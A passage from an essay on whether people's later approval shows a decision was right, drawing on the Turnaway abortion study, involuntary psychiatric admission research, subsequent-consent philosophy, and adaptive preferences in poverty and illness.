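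A more basic problem is that the two questions differ. The women who had abortions judged a decision they had made, in the circumstances at the time, while the women whom clinics turned away said what they now wished. By the time most of this second group answered, the question was in effect whether they wished that a child they knew had not been born. The 96% who answered no could include mothers who still believed that they had been right to ask for an abortion and that the clinic should have agreed, as well as mothers who were grateful to the clinic for refusing.

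The study also does not cover everyone who is refused an abortion today. The researchers recruited women whose pregnancies were past a clinic's limit, and they did so long before the Supreme Court allowed states to ban abortion in 2022. Women under a ban may be refused much earlier in pregnancy.

### How each side uses the result

Supporters of abortion rights cite the women who had abortions. UCSF's *Five years after abortion* (2020) presents the results as debunking the idea that most women suffer emotionally from an abortion. Daily Kos' *Even 5 Years After an Abortion 99% of Women Still Feel Relief* overstates the data, because the 99% is the modelled share of women who thought the decision was right. Relief was still the women's strongest emotion after five years, but it averaged only 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means "a little". Most women by then felt little or nothing about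 the abortion.

*Is relief the most common reaction to abortion?*, a paper by critics of this research, challenges the abortion provider Planned Parenthood's similar statement that over 95% of people mostly felt relief. The Turnaway results don't support that wording either, since 51% of the women had mainly positive emotions about their abortion in the first week.

Opponents of abortion cite the women who gave birth after being denied one. Students for Life of America (2021) published a passage saying that 7% of these women still wished they had had the abortion at the child's first birthday, and 4% after five years. Both figures are slightly too high because they include women who did not know whether they wished this.

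Snyder, who writes for the anti-abortion group Secular Pro-Life, objects that the researchers treat later approval differently in women who had abortions and women who were denied them. When women approve of their abortions, the researchers call it "decision rightness". When women who were denied an abortion stop wishing they had had one, Diana Greene Foster, who led the study, describes them as reconciling themselves to parenting. In effect, the researchers give the first group's approval a tracking reading and the second group's an acceptance reading.

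Snyder has a point, since both groups were looking back on an outcome they could no longer change. But Snyder is wrong that nothing in the survey questions justifies a difference, because only one of the questions was about a decision. Also, women who had the abortion wanted it beforehand and still approved of it afterwards, whereas most of the others changed their minds. A change of mind could come from learning or from acceptance. An unchanged view needs less explaining, although people also defend choices they have made.

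When Rocca and colleagues were writing, 27 American states required women to wait before an abortion, on the assumption that many would regret it, and eight gave every patient material claiming that abortion causes lasting emotional harm. The results for women who had abortions count against that prediction, at least over five years and for the women who took part. The results for women who were refused one count equally against the prediction that they would spend years wishing they had had it. But almost all the women in both groups came to approve of what had happened, so their approval can't show which outcome was better.

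### Love that does not exist yet

Harman's work on gladness helps explain how this can happen without anyone being confused. Harman imagines a pregnant woman who reasons that if she continues the pregnancy, she will love the child and be glad she did not have an abortion, so she should not have one. Harman accepts that the woman would be glad, and entirely reasonably, but argues that it is a mistake to treat that future gladness as a reason against abortion now, before she loves the child.

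Harman rejects the principle that a person should adopt the reasonable preferences she expects to have later because of cases like this. The matching principle for beliefs is more plausible because beliefs always aim at the truth, which is the same for everyone. Preferences have no such fixed aim, since what it is reasonable for someone to prefer depends partly on whom she loves, which changes over time.

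People whose parents nearly chose abortion sometimes argue from their own existence that all abortions must be wrong. They reason that they are glad to be alive, that everyone who knows them is glad too, and that their case is not special. Harman rejects this argument because the gladness is a response to a person who now has thoughts and relationships. It does not follow that, before that person developed, everyone should have preferred the pregnancy to continue.

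This does not settle the main dispute about abortion. Someone who believes that a fetus has a right to life from the start can agree with Harman, because that belief does not depend on anyone's later gladness. Harman also thinks that whether there is a moral reason against early abortion depends on the moral status of the fetus. The objection applies equally to later approval of an abortion. A woman may be glad she had one because she is attached to a career, a partner or another child that she would not otherwise have had, but she had none of these when she decided.

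Harman describes a case in which someone would be gladder after the worse choice, which suggests that the strength of people's gladness is not a reliable guide to which choice was better. Mary has four children and is just managing to combine her family with her work. A fifth child would make life considerably worse for all of them. If she has no more children, she will be mildly glad that she was sensible. If she has the fifth, she will love the child so much that she can't bear the thought of the child not existing, even though she will see that stopping at four would have been wiser. In terms of the earlier model, love produces a much larger acceptance shift than prudence does.

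In Harman's example of the paper and the film, the writer should stay in because the paper matters more, and she will be glad she did for the same reason. A parent's gladness about a child, however, comes largely from an attachment that would form whether or not the decision was wise.

### Parfit's young mother

Harman's fourteen-year-old resembles a case in the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A girl of that age decides to have a child and gives the child a poor start in life because she is so young. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child and given that child a better start. Her decision seems clearly mistaken. Yet she loves her child, and the child, whose life is worth living, is glad to have been born.

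The child cannot say that waiting would have been better for her, because she would not exist if her mother had waited. So neither she nor her mother, the two people most affected, wishes the decision undone. The decision would count as a success under a later-approval criterion.

The philosopher R. Jay Wallace used the case in his book *The View from Here* to explain how someone can be unable to regret a decision that she should not have made. *Précis of The View from Here* (Wallace, 2016) defines regret as a preference, all things considered, that something had been otherwise, and affirmation as the opposite preference. A person can't have both about the same thing at the same time.

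The mother affirms her child's existence. The child could exist only if she conceived when she did, so she is committed to affirming her decision to conceive then. Wallace compares affirmation to an intention. Someone who intends to reach a goal is committed to taking the necessary steps, and someone who affirms a person is similarly committed to affirming whatever was necessary for that person to exist. But all the objections to the mother's decision were sound when she made it and remain sound. For Wallace, her inability to regret the decision does not justify it after the fact.

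This commitment does not arise with everything people are pleased about. A parent can be delighted that a firefighter saved her children and still wish there had been no fire, because she cares about her children's safety, and they would have been safe without the fire. The young mother could not have had this child by waiting, although Wallace (2016) points out in *Replies to Symposiasts on The View from Here* that she can wish she could have.

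In *The View from Here*, a review in the London Review of Books, the philosopher Thomas Nagel applies the argument to abortion. A pregnant woman may know that she would come to love a child and be unable to regret its birth, but Nagel thinks this gives her no reason to continue the pregnancy. By the same argument, the Turnaway mothers' love for their children would neither justify the limits that led clinics to refuse the women abortions nor show that those limits were unjust. Whether the limits were just depends on the arguments for and against them.

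### How far back gladness reaches

Wallace accepts that if loving someone commits us to affirming everything that was necessary for that person's existence, we may have to affirm historical atrocities. Most people exist only because particular ancestors met, and some of those ancestors met because of a war or a famine.

Nagel proposes a kind of statute of limitations, under which we can take the distant past as given. Jones's deeper objection, in *Regret and Affirmation*, is that love gives us a reason to rejoice that someone exists but does not require us to approve of how they came to exist. Someone whose great-grandparents were brought together by a famine could not complain that we love them too little if we do not welcome the famine. A person can also regret some parts of the past and be glad of others without forming an overall preference.

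Their disagreement affects how much we can learn from a mother's answer. If Wallace is right about how love affects most parents, nearly all of them will be unable to wish that events had gone differently, whether those events were good or terrible. Jones allows that a mother can love her child and still object to what happened to her, so her answer could be informative. But such a mother had little opportunity to express that view in answering the Turnaway question, because she could not say yes without seeming to wish her child away.

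### If the love is a response to real value

A defender of the tracking reading can fairly object that this account makes a mother's love sound like the distortion in Sharot's experiment, where the holiday choices were meaningless. On this view, the mother's case is different because she knows her child better than anyone else does, and what she loves in the child is real. She could not know this person when she was pregnant, so her change of mind is a discovery.

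Véronique Munoz-Dardé makes a related point about Wallace's other main example, the philosopher Bernard Williams's story of a painter modelled on Gauguin who abandons his family, produces great work in Tahiti and cannot regret leaving. She suggests that the painter, having lived the life, is better placed to judge whether it had enough significance. In the *Replies*, Wallace says he cannot see how this significance could justify the decision to leave except by affecting what the painter can later regret, and he has already argued that being unable to regret a decision does not justify it.

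The tracking reading is right about the child. A mother's gladness is good evidence that her child's life is valuable and that she cherishes much in her own. It may also correct an earlier fear that she would never love the child. If things had gone badly enough, she might well have wished she had been able to have the abortion, so her gladness rules out some possible disasters.

Later gladness about a child is much weaker evidence that having the child was better than the alternative. If Parfit's young mother had waited, she would have loved the later child just as much, and that child would have been just as real. A woman who had an abortion may love a child she had afterwards, or value work that she could not otherwise have done, and these attachments are also a response to real value.

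An opponent of abortion may reply that this treats the two outcomes too evenly, because one of them lacks a person who would have lived. A supporter of abortion rights may answer that nobody loses a life if a fetus is not yet a person, and that a pregnant woman has a claim to decide what happens to her body. People disagree about abortion over these questions, and the mother's love for her child does not settle them.

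### Glad, better and right

When a woman says she wouldn't change what happened, she could mean that she is glad it happened, that it was the better outcome, or that it was right to do it. The table gives an example of each of four combinations of these claims.

| Case | Glad it happened? | Better outcome? | Right to do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A writer works on her paper instead of seeing a film | Yes | Yes | Yes |
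| A friend breaks a promise to drive you to the airport, and the plane you miss crashes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A fourteen-year-old has a child whom she comes to love | Yes | No | No |
| You open a mysterious box that everyone recommended, and hate it | No | No | Yes |

The airport case is Wallace's, as Nagel retells it. You can't wish that you had caught the plane, but your friend should still have kept the promise. The box is adapted from Harman's paper on testimony. It was sensible to rely on what everyone told you, though they turned out wrong about you. The verdicts on the young mother also follow Harman. In them, "better" means better overall, since waiting would not have been better for her actual child.

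In the Turnaway Study, women who gave birth after being denied an abortion were asked roughly whether they were glad, while women who had abortions were asked some version of whether the decision was right for them. Neither question was about which outcome was better. The figures on income, health and children's development are relevant to that, but they leave out most of what people value in having a child or in not having one.

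People can make these distinctions when asked. Harman imagines a woman who says that she should not have had a child as a teenager, that she loves her son and would change nothing, and that she would not recommend it to anyone. Harman also imagines a parent who sets her gladness aside, considers what she has gained and lost by having the child and what her life would otherwise have been like, and concludes that having the child was for the best. That parent may know something useful to a person deciding whether to have children.

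Harman therefore suggests asking people for their reasons. If the main reason is that this child would not otherwise exist, the answer gives little information about which life was better. Snyder quotes a mother from the Turnaway interviews who cries when she looks at her son and wonders how she could ever have considered an abortion. She attributes this reaction to how much she loves him. A survey could ask women in both groups what they had gained and lost, whether another outcome might have been better for them, and whether the clinic had made the right decision. A mother could answer the last two questions without having to say she wished her son had not been born.

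## Psychiatric patients' later views of being admitted against their will

Psychiatrists who admit patients against their will often expect the patients to agree with the decision later, whereas the clinics in the Turnaway Study did not turn women away in the hope of later approval. Researchers have used patients' later agreement to measure whether an admission was a success, so psychiatry has been trying out something close to a later-approval criterion for about fifty years.

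### Stone's "thank you" theory

In 1975 Alan Stone, a psychiatrist who taught law and medicine at Harvard, proposed a new basis for civil commitment, the legal procedure for holding someone in a psychiatric hospital without a criminal charge. In *Mental Health and Law*, a review of Stone's book of the same name, Peele (1976) describes this "thank you" theory as a simple test of whether a former patient, once rational again, would thank the people who locked her up and treated her against her will.

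Many laws at the time allowed commitment only if a patient was dangerous. Stone doubted that psychiatrists could predict dangerousness, and he feared that hospitals would hold people they could not treat and release people they could. He wanted to leave dangerous behaviour to the criminal law and commit people only if they stood to benefit.

In Stone's own wording, which Robitscher quotes in another review, the test is whether a reasonable person with that illness would give up some freedom, in that particular hospital, for treatment with a known range of results. Stone also required a serious and reliably diagnosed illness, a patient who was not competent to refuse, and a decent institution. A judge could apply all these criteria before the admission, and they could be met even if the patient stayed angry for life. Researchers have mostly tested the other version, which depends on what actual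 patients say later.

The theory soon appeared in a survey of judges, which Bloom, Shore and Treleaven (1979) published as *Oregon's Civil Commitment Statute*. Nyttingnes, Husum and colleagues (2026), in *Patient experiences of coercion in mental healthcare*, still cite it as part of the case for keeping some forced admissions, which leading patient organisations want to abolish.

### Needing hospital without being grateful for it

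*Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* (Gardner and colleagues, 1999) describes an early test by Kane and colleagues, who interviewed 75 committed patients and then, before discharge, interviewed 35 who had objected strongly again. Their views had become more favourable, but people selected for extreme answers tend to give milder ones the next time, as happened with the art student's ratings.

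Gardner and colleagues avoided selecting patients this way. They interviewed 433 people within two days of admission to hospitals in Pennsylvania and Virginia, and interviewed 270 of them again about a month after discharge. Of 64 patients who had first said they did not need to be in hospital, 33 (52%) now said they had needed it. Of 198 who had first said they needed it, only 9 now said they had not. If people had been answering inconsistently, about as many should have switched each way, so most of the 33 changes were probably real.

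The 52% figure overstates the support for Stone's theory because it includes people who entered hospital voluntarily while doubting they needed to. Among committed patients who had said they did not need to be in hospital, 61% still said so afterwards.

Gardner and colleagues also asked patients how much pressure they had felt, how fairly people had treated them and how they felt about being admitted, and these answers hardly changed. The study found little sign that coerced patients were grateful, even among those who had decided that they needed the hospital.

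The stable answers about fairness serve as a control, like the unchanged control idea in the study of AI-generated ideas. If patients had merely cheered up or come to terms with the whole episode, they should also have remembered the admission as fairer. Only their view of whether they had needed hospital changed, which favours the tracking reading. Some rationalization is still possible, since weeks on a ward may be easier to bear if patients believe they were necessary. Gardner and colleagues also suspect that some patients had been ambivalent from the start but would not say so while others were pressing them to go in.

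Among patients who at first denied needing to be in hospital, 44% of those who felt coerced later changed their minds, compared with 72% of those who did not. This fits poorly with the idea that people rationalize whatever they cannot escape, although Laurin and colleagues doubted that the idea would hold for restrictions as sudden as hospital admission.

*Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people* reports that many young patients later say they are thankful for forced treatment, particularly if they have good relationships with their carers and clinicians. Many people interviewed in *Severe and Enduring Eating Disorders* came to think that hospital treatment had been necessary, but the group's view of it was negative overall.

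### From one month to one year

*Patients' views of involuntary hospital admission after 1 and 3 months* (Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues, 2010) is the largest test. The researchers recruited 2,326 involuntary patients in 11 European countries within a week of admission. One month and three months after admission, they asked, "Today, do you find it right or wrong that you were admitted to hospital?" Patients answered on a scale from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right), with anything above 5 counted as "right".

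A linked study used the same scale in 22 English hospitals, including the two English ones in the European study, and followed patients for a year.

| Patients who called the admission right | 1 month | 3 months | 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 countries | 55% | 63% | – |
| Lowest country | 39% (Lithuania) | 46% (Sweden) | – |
| Highest country | 71% (Italy) | 86% (Italy) | – |
| 20 other English hospitals | 45% | 50% | – |
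| All 22 English hospitals | – | – | 40% |

Differences in patients' diagnoses, symptoms and backgrounds did not explain why their views varied between countries. Patients were most positive in countries such as Slovakia and Germany, where the law protects them relatively well, and least positive in England, where, by the researchers' count, it protects them least. But legal protection does not explain many of the differences between countries, and Priebe and colleagues call any such explanation speculative. People in some countries may also give higher ratings in general.

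The English decline is harder to explain by an acceptance shift that grows with time. Different people dropped out at each stage, so part of the decline may not reflect changes of mind. Still, patients had a reason to view their admission less favourably. Doctors had readmitted 15% of them by force within the year, and *Predictors of clinical and social outcomes* (Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues, 2011) reports only limited average improvements in health and social circumstances. On the tracking reading, a patient who concludes from such a year that the admission achieved little is using hindsight as they should.

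English patients who had been functioning worst at admission were more likely to say a year later that the admission was justified, which also suggests that their answers reflected something real about their cases. Patients who had been more satisfied with their treatment in the first week were also more likely to say so. Under Stone's theory, doctors should wait for the patient's opinion after recovery, but patients' opinions while they were still very ill predicted their later ones.

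### Needed, right or pleased

*Outcomes of involuntary hospital admission* (Katsakou and Priebe, 2006) reviewed earlier studies in which between 33% and 81% of patients later approved of their admission or treatment. The figure varied with the time since admission and the wording of the question. *Coercion in psychiatric care* notes that the range combines patients who thought the admission was justified with patients who thought the treatment was beneficial.

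In a South African study, *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal*, two-thirds of the patients recognised at discharge that they had needed hospital, but only a little over a third of the same group were pleased that they had been admitted. A hospital with a target of 50% approval would therefore meet it only if it used the first question.

The European question has a different weakness in that it leaves out the use of force. A patient could reasonably answer 8 if she thought she belonged in hospital but that the police should not have taken her there in handcuffs. The question put to the Turnaway mothers had the same weakness.

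After three months, 37% of patients did not call the admission right, but this figure depends on the cut-off. It includes about 11% of all patients who chose 5, the neutral midpoint. Only about a quarter placed the admission on the "wrong" side of the scale.

Even quite severe treatment made little difference to these answers. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, an analysis of ten of the European countries, compared patients whom staff had medicated by force with the rest. At three months, 57.7% of the forcibly medicated patients and 64.6% of the others approved of their admission. The gap remained after adjustment for other differences between patients, but a health service that relied on approval to monitor its use of force would see only a small difference.

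### Patients missing from the figures

The European study had 4,651 eligible patients. Of these, 728 absconded or left hospital before an interview, 771 were too unwell and 826 refused. By three months the researchers had ratings from 1,497 people, about a third of those eligible. The 63% who approved were about 940 people. If every missing patient had disapproved, the true figure would be 20%, and if every one had approved, it would be 88%.

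Neither extreme is likely. Patients who stayed in the study resembled those who left in age, diagnosis and the other recorded characteristics, and English patients who never took part resembled those who did. But these comparisons did not include patients' opinions of their admission. Someone who absconds from a ward, or refuses to speak to a researcher introduced by ward staff, may well be angrier than average.

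Drop-out could account for the rise between one month and three. Ratings were available from 1,732 patients at one month and 1,497 at three months. If the drop of 235 had consisted entirely of patients who disapproved, the approval rate would have risen from 55% to 64% without anyone changing their mind. That assumption is extreme, but drop-out could explain part of the rise if patients who disapproved were just more likely to leave the study.

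In England, only a quarter of eligible patients gave an interview after a year, and the researchers thought the 40% approval rate might have been even lower if all of them had taken part. Priebe (2007), using the same project, warned in *What patients' characteristics predict outcome?* that studying only the patients who take part can bias the findings.

Where patients are when they answer also matters. Half of the European patients were still in hospital at one month. A patient who depends on the staff for her release has a reason to be polite about them, even to an outside researcher.

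### The reasons patients give

Researchers also interviewed some of the English patients at length and sorted them into those who thought the admission was right, those who thought it was wrong and those with mixed views. Most people in all three groups said they had felt unwell before admission. They disagreed more about whether force had been necessary.

Several of the reasons patients gave in favour of their admission rest on information they lacked, or could not use, at the time. One man had stabbed his brother's partner and believed he would have killed someone or himself if he had stayed free. Another patient remembered doing things that seemed odd only after the illness passed. Other people can check such claims, at least in part, against police records or a relative's account. A schoolteacher was glad to have avoided being sacked, which relies on a plausible prediction of what would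 have happened without admission.

Other reasons look closer to acceptance. One patient thought the admission had been good because it led to medication, which "must be helping". She may be right, but she seems to have inferred that the medication helped because she was being treated with it, not because she noticed a benefit. People in the memory experiments similarly inferred that an option had good features because they had chosen it.

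Resignation can also be mistaken for agreement, since patients who feel either way might behave identically on a busy ward. *Exploring the initial experience of hospitalisation to an acute psychiatric ward* separates patients who came to see the ward as good for them from those who had merely decided to get through it. One patient in the second group swallowed his tablets and kept quiet because he expected staff to hold him down and inject him if he refused.

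Patients who thought the admission wrong had also learned things since. One said that neighbours called her mad and children stoned her windows after the police dragged her from her home. Another said the admission had ended his career as a professional cricketer. Others believed that daily visits from a nurse, or counselling, would have been enough. A psychiatrist signing the papers might not have foreseen the stigma or the lost career, and these consequences are as much a part of hindsight as the averted stabbing.

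Clinicians may answer, sometimes correctly, that some of these patients still lack insight, meaning that they do not recognise their illness. In a small Danish study, *Involuntay hospitalization for purpose of treatment*, Linstow and Urfer-Parnas (2025) interviewed nine patients with schizophrenia at discharge and then asked for their reactions to how their charts described them. None thought the admission had been wholly necessary, and they saw themselves as having been angry, stressed or even well, where the staff had seen psychosis. Comparing the patients' accounts with their charts revealed this disagreement but did not settle it.

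But the answer is dangerous as a general rule. The theory concerns what patients think *once recovered*. If clinicians treat agreement as a sign of recovery, they exclude every patient who disagrees from the test. In the KwaZulu-Natal study, patients with good insight were more often pleased with their admission. The questionnaire that measured insight also supplied the figure for how many recognised the need for hospital, so the two results are not independent. Researchers would need to define recovery another way, such as by whether the patient can work or look after herself.

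### Consent that comes afterwards

Philosophers had been debating a more general version of Stone's idea. Gerald Dworkin described parental authority as a wager on what he called "future-oriented consent". Rosemary Carter extended this to adults in *Justifying Paternalism* (1977), which defines a paternalistic act as coercive interference mainly for the person's own welfare and bases its justification on the person's actual consent. Under Carter's conditions, as Van De Veer reproduces them in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (1979), this consent may come before or after the act. After the act, it is enough that the person would consent if someone asked her or gave her a relevant piece of information.

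One objection is that an intervention can produce the consent meant to justify it, as shock therapy does in Rawls's example. Even without such a treatment, if a hospital released patients only when they agreed that they had needed to be admitted, nearly everyone who left would agree.

Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, replies that brainwashing can produce consent in advance just as easily, and nobody concludes that advance consent is worthless. He also distinguishes consent from gratitude. In his view, consenting afterwards means giving up the right to complain or seek compensation. If a prankster throws your bag into a river just after a poisonous scorpion has crawled into it, you can be glad and still demand payment for the bag.

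By that standard, the surveys used the wrong question. Gardner's patients who believed they had needed hospital but still resented the coercion resemble the owner of the bag, and the cricketer wanted to sue. A better question would be whether the patient would complain if doing so had no drawbacks for her.

A doctor cannot know whether a patient will later approve of being admitted, and some patients die before anyone can ask. Chwang answers that a reasonable expectation of consent may be enough, as it is when a surgeon relies on a consent form without knowing it was forged. But he requires consent to be highly likely. If only 40% of patients approve after a year, a doctor who knows nothing else about a patient should expect that she will not approve.

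One could drop the requirement that the patient ever agrees. In John Stuart Mill's example, a bystander pulls someone back from an unsafe bridge. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* argues that the rescue remains justified even if the person later condemns it, as long as nobody knew he would, but that rescuing him again would be wrong. This limit would matter a good deal in psychiatry, because 71% of the European patients had been in hospital before. Doctors could have asked many of them between admissions what they wanted to happen next time. Their answers, given while they were well, would be advance consent or refusal, and would avoid most of the puzzles about later consent.

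### Excluding consent that the treatment caused

The simplest repair to Carter's theory is to ignore any approval that the intervention caused. This excludes brainwashing, but also the best cases for the tracking reading. If medication ends a woman's false belief that her neighbours are poisoning her, and she then agrees that she needed treatment, the treatment caused her agreement by removing that belief.

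Chwang proposes a narrower repair that would exclude approval produced by bypassing a person's rational faculties. The approval of the man on the bridge would count, because he can still make up his own mind about having been grabbed. Psychiatric drugs are harder to classify because they act on the brain without offering reasons, but may restore the ability to weigh them. Whether a patient's approval counts then depends on whether her thinking was worse before or after treatment, which she and her doctors often disagree about. Chwang leaves the details to later work.

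Another proposal, which Chwang takes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, is to use the opinion the person held when her choice was most fully voluntary. This works for a patient who refused treatment while delirious. It helps less if some of the patients in the English figures approved at three months and disapproved at a year, since they may have been equally competent both times.

None of these repairs requires knowing what the patient would have thought if nobody had admitted her. The studies followed people who were admitted and did not ask people whom doctors had assessed and sent home whether they were glad. Some would presumably be grateful to have kept their jobs and stayed out of hospital, and others would wish that someone had stepped in.

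A randomised trial of forced admission may be impossible for ethical and practical reasons, as Priebe and colleagues point out. But rates of involuntary admission vary more than tenfold between European countries, so many people who would be held in hospital in one country stay at home in another. Researchers could find patients with similar symptoms in countries with high and low rates, ask both groups the same questions, and measure their health, work and safety in ways that do not depend on anyone's approval.

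## Sour grapes and adaptation to poverty, illness and disability

Poverty, chronic illness and disability can last a lifetime, so people living with them may never be able to compare their lives with an alternative, as most psychiatric patients can once they leave the ward. Many say they are content. Philosophers and economists have argued since the 1980s about how far to trust these reports, often starting from the fable of the fox who could not reach the grapes and called them sour.

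### How the fox changed his mind

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster used the fable to argue against utilitarianism, which in one common form judges policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. If someone fences off the grapes, a utilitarian of this kind sees no loss to the fox, because he already thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he can't get them, so using his opinion to justify the fence would be circular.

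A preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's *Sour Grapes* divides the objection in two. First, if people's wants could adapt without limit, every policy would satisfy them, and utilitarianism could not tell a government what to do. Every outcome would then fail the opposite-outcome test. Second, even where wants adapt only partly, it seems wrong to count satisfying an adapted want as a success.

Elster does not object when people set out to give up desires that bring frustration, as a Stoic or a Buddhist may. He calls this deliberate work on oneself character planning. By contrast, a drive to escape frustration changed the fox's desire without his knowledge. Elster also thinks that people who plan their characters usually learn to value what they have, while the fox belittles what he can't have.

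Learning also changes what people want, and Elster thinks a utilitarian can rely on wants that change through learning. Suppose a woman prefers village life, has to move to the city, and comes to prefer the city. She may have discovered what cities offer or merely resigned herself. Elster's test is whether her preference would reverse if she could live in the village again. A preference based on what she learned about cities should last after she moves back, so if she returns to preferring the village, she had probably just adapted to living in the city.

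This test is easier to run than the opposite-outcome test, which asks what she would have thought had she never left, but it can still mislead. After thirty years she may want to stay in the city because her friends are there, even though city life taught her nothing that would have justified the move. Or she may go back to preferring the village because she now has small children, which is a sensible reason and not a sign of sour grapes.

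Elster adds a condition that we can apply without waiting for her to move. If she wants to stay in the city and is free to leave, necessity can't have shaped her wish to stay. But she must also believe she is free, and someone who gave up on the village long ago may never check whether she could now afford to return.

Adaptation also complicates attempts to measure freedom. If people count as freer when they can do more of what they prefer, a prisoner who stops wanting to leave counts as freer while still locked up. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, warns that rankings of freedom based on people's overall preferences risk this mistake.

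### Widows and widowers in Singur

Elster objects that adapted preferences are not autonomous. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, distinguishes this from an objection by the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. They worry that a person's contentment can hide how badly off she is, whether or not the contentment is her own doing.

Sen's best-known example comes from Bengal. In 1944, the year after a famine that killed at least two million people, the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed Singur, near Calcutta. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen compared how widows and widowers there had described their own health.

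| Own description of health | Widowers | Widows |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| "Indifferent" | 45.6% | 0% |
| Either | 48.5% | 2.5% |

Almost the same share of each group said they were ill. The difference is entirely in reports of "indifferent" health, a vaguer complaint. Illness has fairly clear medical signs, as Sen points out, but whether people consider their health indifferent depends more on what they expect of it. He interprets the widows' answers as a sign that they had learned to expect very little.

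The survey can't prove this, because we can't tell from the answers how healthy the two groups were. Bengali women often married much older men and rarely remarried, so the widows may have been younger than the widowers. Some widows may also have felt unwell but thought it improper to tell an official. Still, it is hard to believe that no widow in a district just out of a famine was in middling health.

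Other evidence also makes it unlikely that the widows were as healthy as they said. Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, reports that Indian women tended to get less food and medical care than men, and that females under 35 died at higher rates than males. With Africa's ratio of women to men, India would have had about 30 million more women.

Sen later found a similar mismatch when he compared Indian states. People in Kerala, who live unusually long, report far more illness than people in Bihar, who die younger. Keralans are also better educated and see doctors more often, so they may be quicker to recognise an illness. If a health ministry allocated money by reported illness, it would favour Kerala over Bihar.

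Sen explains adaptation differently from Elster. Qizilbash (2007), in *The Adaptation Problem, Evolution and Normative Economics*, notes that Sen emphasises the worst-off people's need to survive. Someone with no prospect of a better life has good reason to limit her desires to what she can get and to enjoy what Sen calls "small mercies". Her adaptation may therefore be entirely sensible, unlike the fox's, but it still makes her happiness a poor measure of how well she is doing.

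Adaptation can also make a woman worse off. Sen treats a family as a bargain in which all members gain by cooperating but have conflicting interests over who gets what. If a woman attaches less value to her own well-being, she tends to get a worse deal. She may eat last or go without a doctor, and have less strength and money to bargain with next time. Judging outcomes by later approval could do the same on a larger scale, since it would find the fewest failures among people who had learned to ask for the least.

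Nussbaum used interviews with Indian women to make a related case in *Women and Human Development* (2000). One of them, Jayamma, carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for decades. Men there earned more and, unlike women, could move up to skilled work. Jayamma did not complain about this or think it was wrong. Nussbaum also met women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who had been badly undernourished and had no reliable clean water. They had not considered their situation unhealthy before a government programme encouraged them to discuss it. Afterwards they demanded clean water and electricity.

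Dirty water makes people ill whatever they think of it, which provides an outside check on the possible objection that the programme simply replaced one set of influenced wants with another. Nussbaum also argues that people who have gained things like literacy rarely want to go back, which on Elster's test suggests that they learned something.

Sen and Nussbaum conclude that governments should use the capability approach, which looks at what people can do and be, such as whether they can read or get enough to eat. David Clark (2009), in *Adaptation, Poverty and Well-Being*, points out that adaptation causes serious problems for this approach too. Someone has to decide which capabilities matter most, and if the poor take part in that decision, as Sen wants, their low expectations may influence it.

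Striking examples can't show how often poor people adapt. In *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, Andrew Clark and colleagues (2014) used surveys that followed almost 54,000 people in Germany between 1985 and 2012. Life satisfaction fell when people became poor, fell further the poorer they were, and showed little sign of recovering while the poverty lasted. This is evidence against the idea that people get used to anything. But these people lived in a rich country, and many had known better times and could see neighbours who were doing well, so the result doesn't rule out adaptation among women who have been poor since birth.

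### Why patients rate their lives higher than others expect

The evidence from illness is better because researchers can find people who have had a condition and recovered. Patients usually rate life with their condition higher than people without it do. This gap has several possible explanations, and only some of them imply that the patients are wrong.

Healthy people who imagine a disability tend to think about what they would lose and the shock of losing it. They forget that a person in a wheelchair spends most of the day on things that have little to do with the wheelchair, such as work or a quarrel with a sister. Patients also acquire skills and routines that outsiders don't know about. If these explanations are right, patients' ratings are more accurate than healthy people's, as the tracking reading implies.

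Other explanations concern how people use the scale. A patient may answer 8 out of 10 and mean "good for someone with my illness". *It must be awful for them*, a study of how patients and other people rate health conditions, suggests that the two groups also start from different reference points. A change in health seems larger to people when it is close to their own state. A patient with moderate lung disease sees a big difference between moderate and severe disease, while both look almost equally bad to someone with healthy lungs, and neither person has to be mistaken.

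Finally, patients may have come to terms with their condition. According to Replication Index's *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* (2026), the dominant view in psychology for decades was that people quickly adjust to changes in their circumstances. This view, known as the hedonic treadmill, goes back to work by Philip Brickman in the 1970s. He and two colleagues studied 29 people paralysed in accidents. The study became famous as evidence for the hedonic treadmill, although the paralysed participants rated their present happiness at 2.96 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 3.82 for people who had not had accidents.

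Later studies that followed the same people over time found less adaptation. Richard Lucas (2007) found that life satisfaction dropped when Germans and Britons became disabled and recovered little. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee (2008) estimated that people who became disabled regained roughly 30% to 50% of the well-being they had lost, depending on how severe the disability was.

Some patients seem to be about as happy as healthy people. Jason Riis and colleagues (2005) used handheld computers to ask 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people about their mood at random moments for a week. The two groups' moods were much the same, though healthy people had expected dialysis to be far worse. The patients had little reason to defend anything when reporting how they felt at that moment, so their answers are harder to attribute to rationalization. However, patients can still badly want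 a new kidney even if their mood is normal.

Patients do not always rate their condition more favorably than the public does. Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005), in *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, found that people with chronic pain rated it as worse than people without it did. The researchers had expected this because pain has no clear outward sign and is easy to underestimate. The result suggests that patients do not automatically come to terms with whatever condition they have.

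### After a colostomy is reversed

A colostomy is an operation that brings the bowel out through the wall of the abdomen, so that waste collects in a bag. Some patients keep the colostomy for life, while others later have a second operation to reconnect the bowel.

Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006), in *Misremembering colostomies?*, surveyed 195 colostomy patients by post, 100 of whom had had the operation reversed. They also recruited 567 members of the public online. They used a method called the time trade-off, which asks how many years in good health would be as good as a longer period with the condition:

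value of life with the condition = years in good health ÷ years with the condition.

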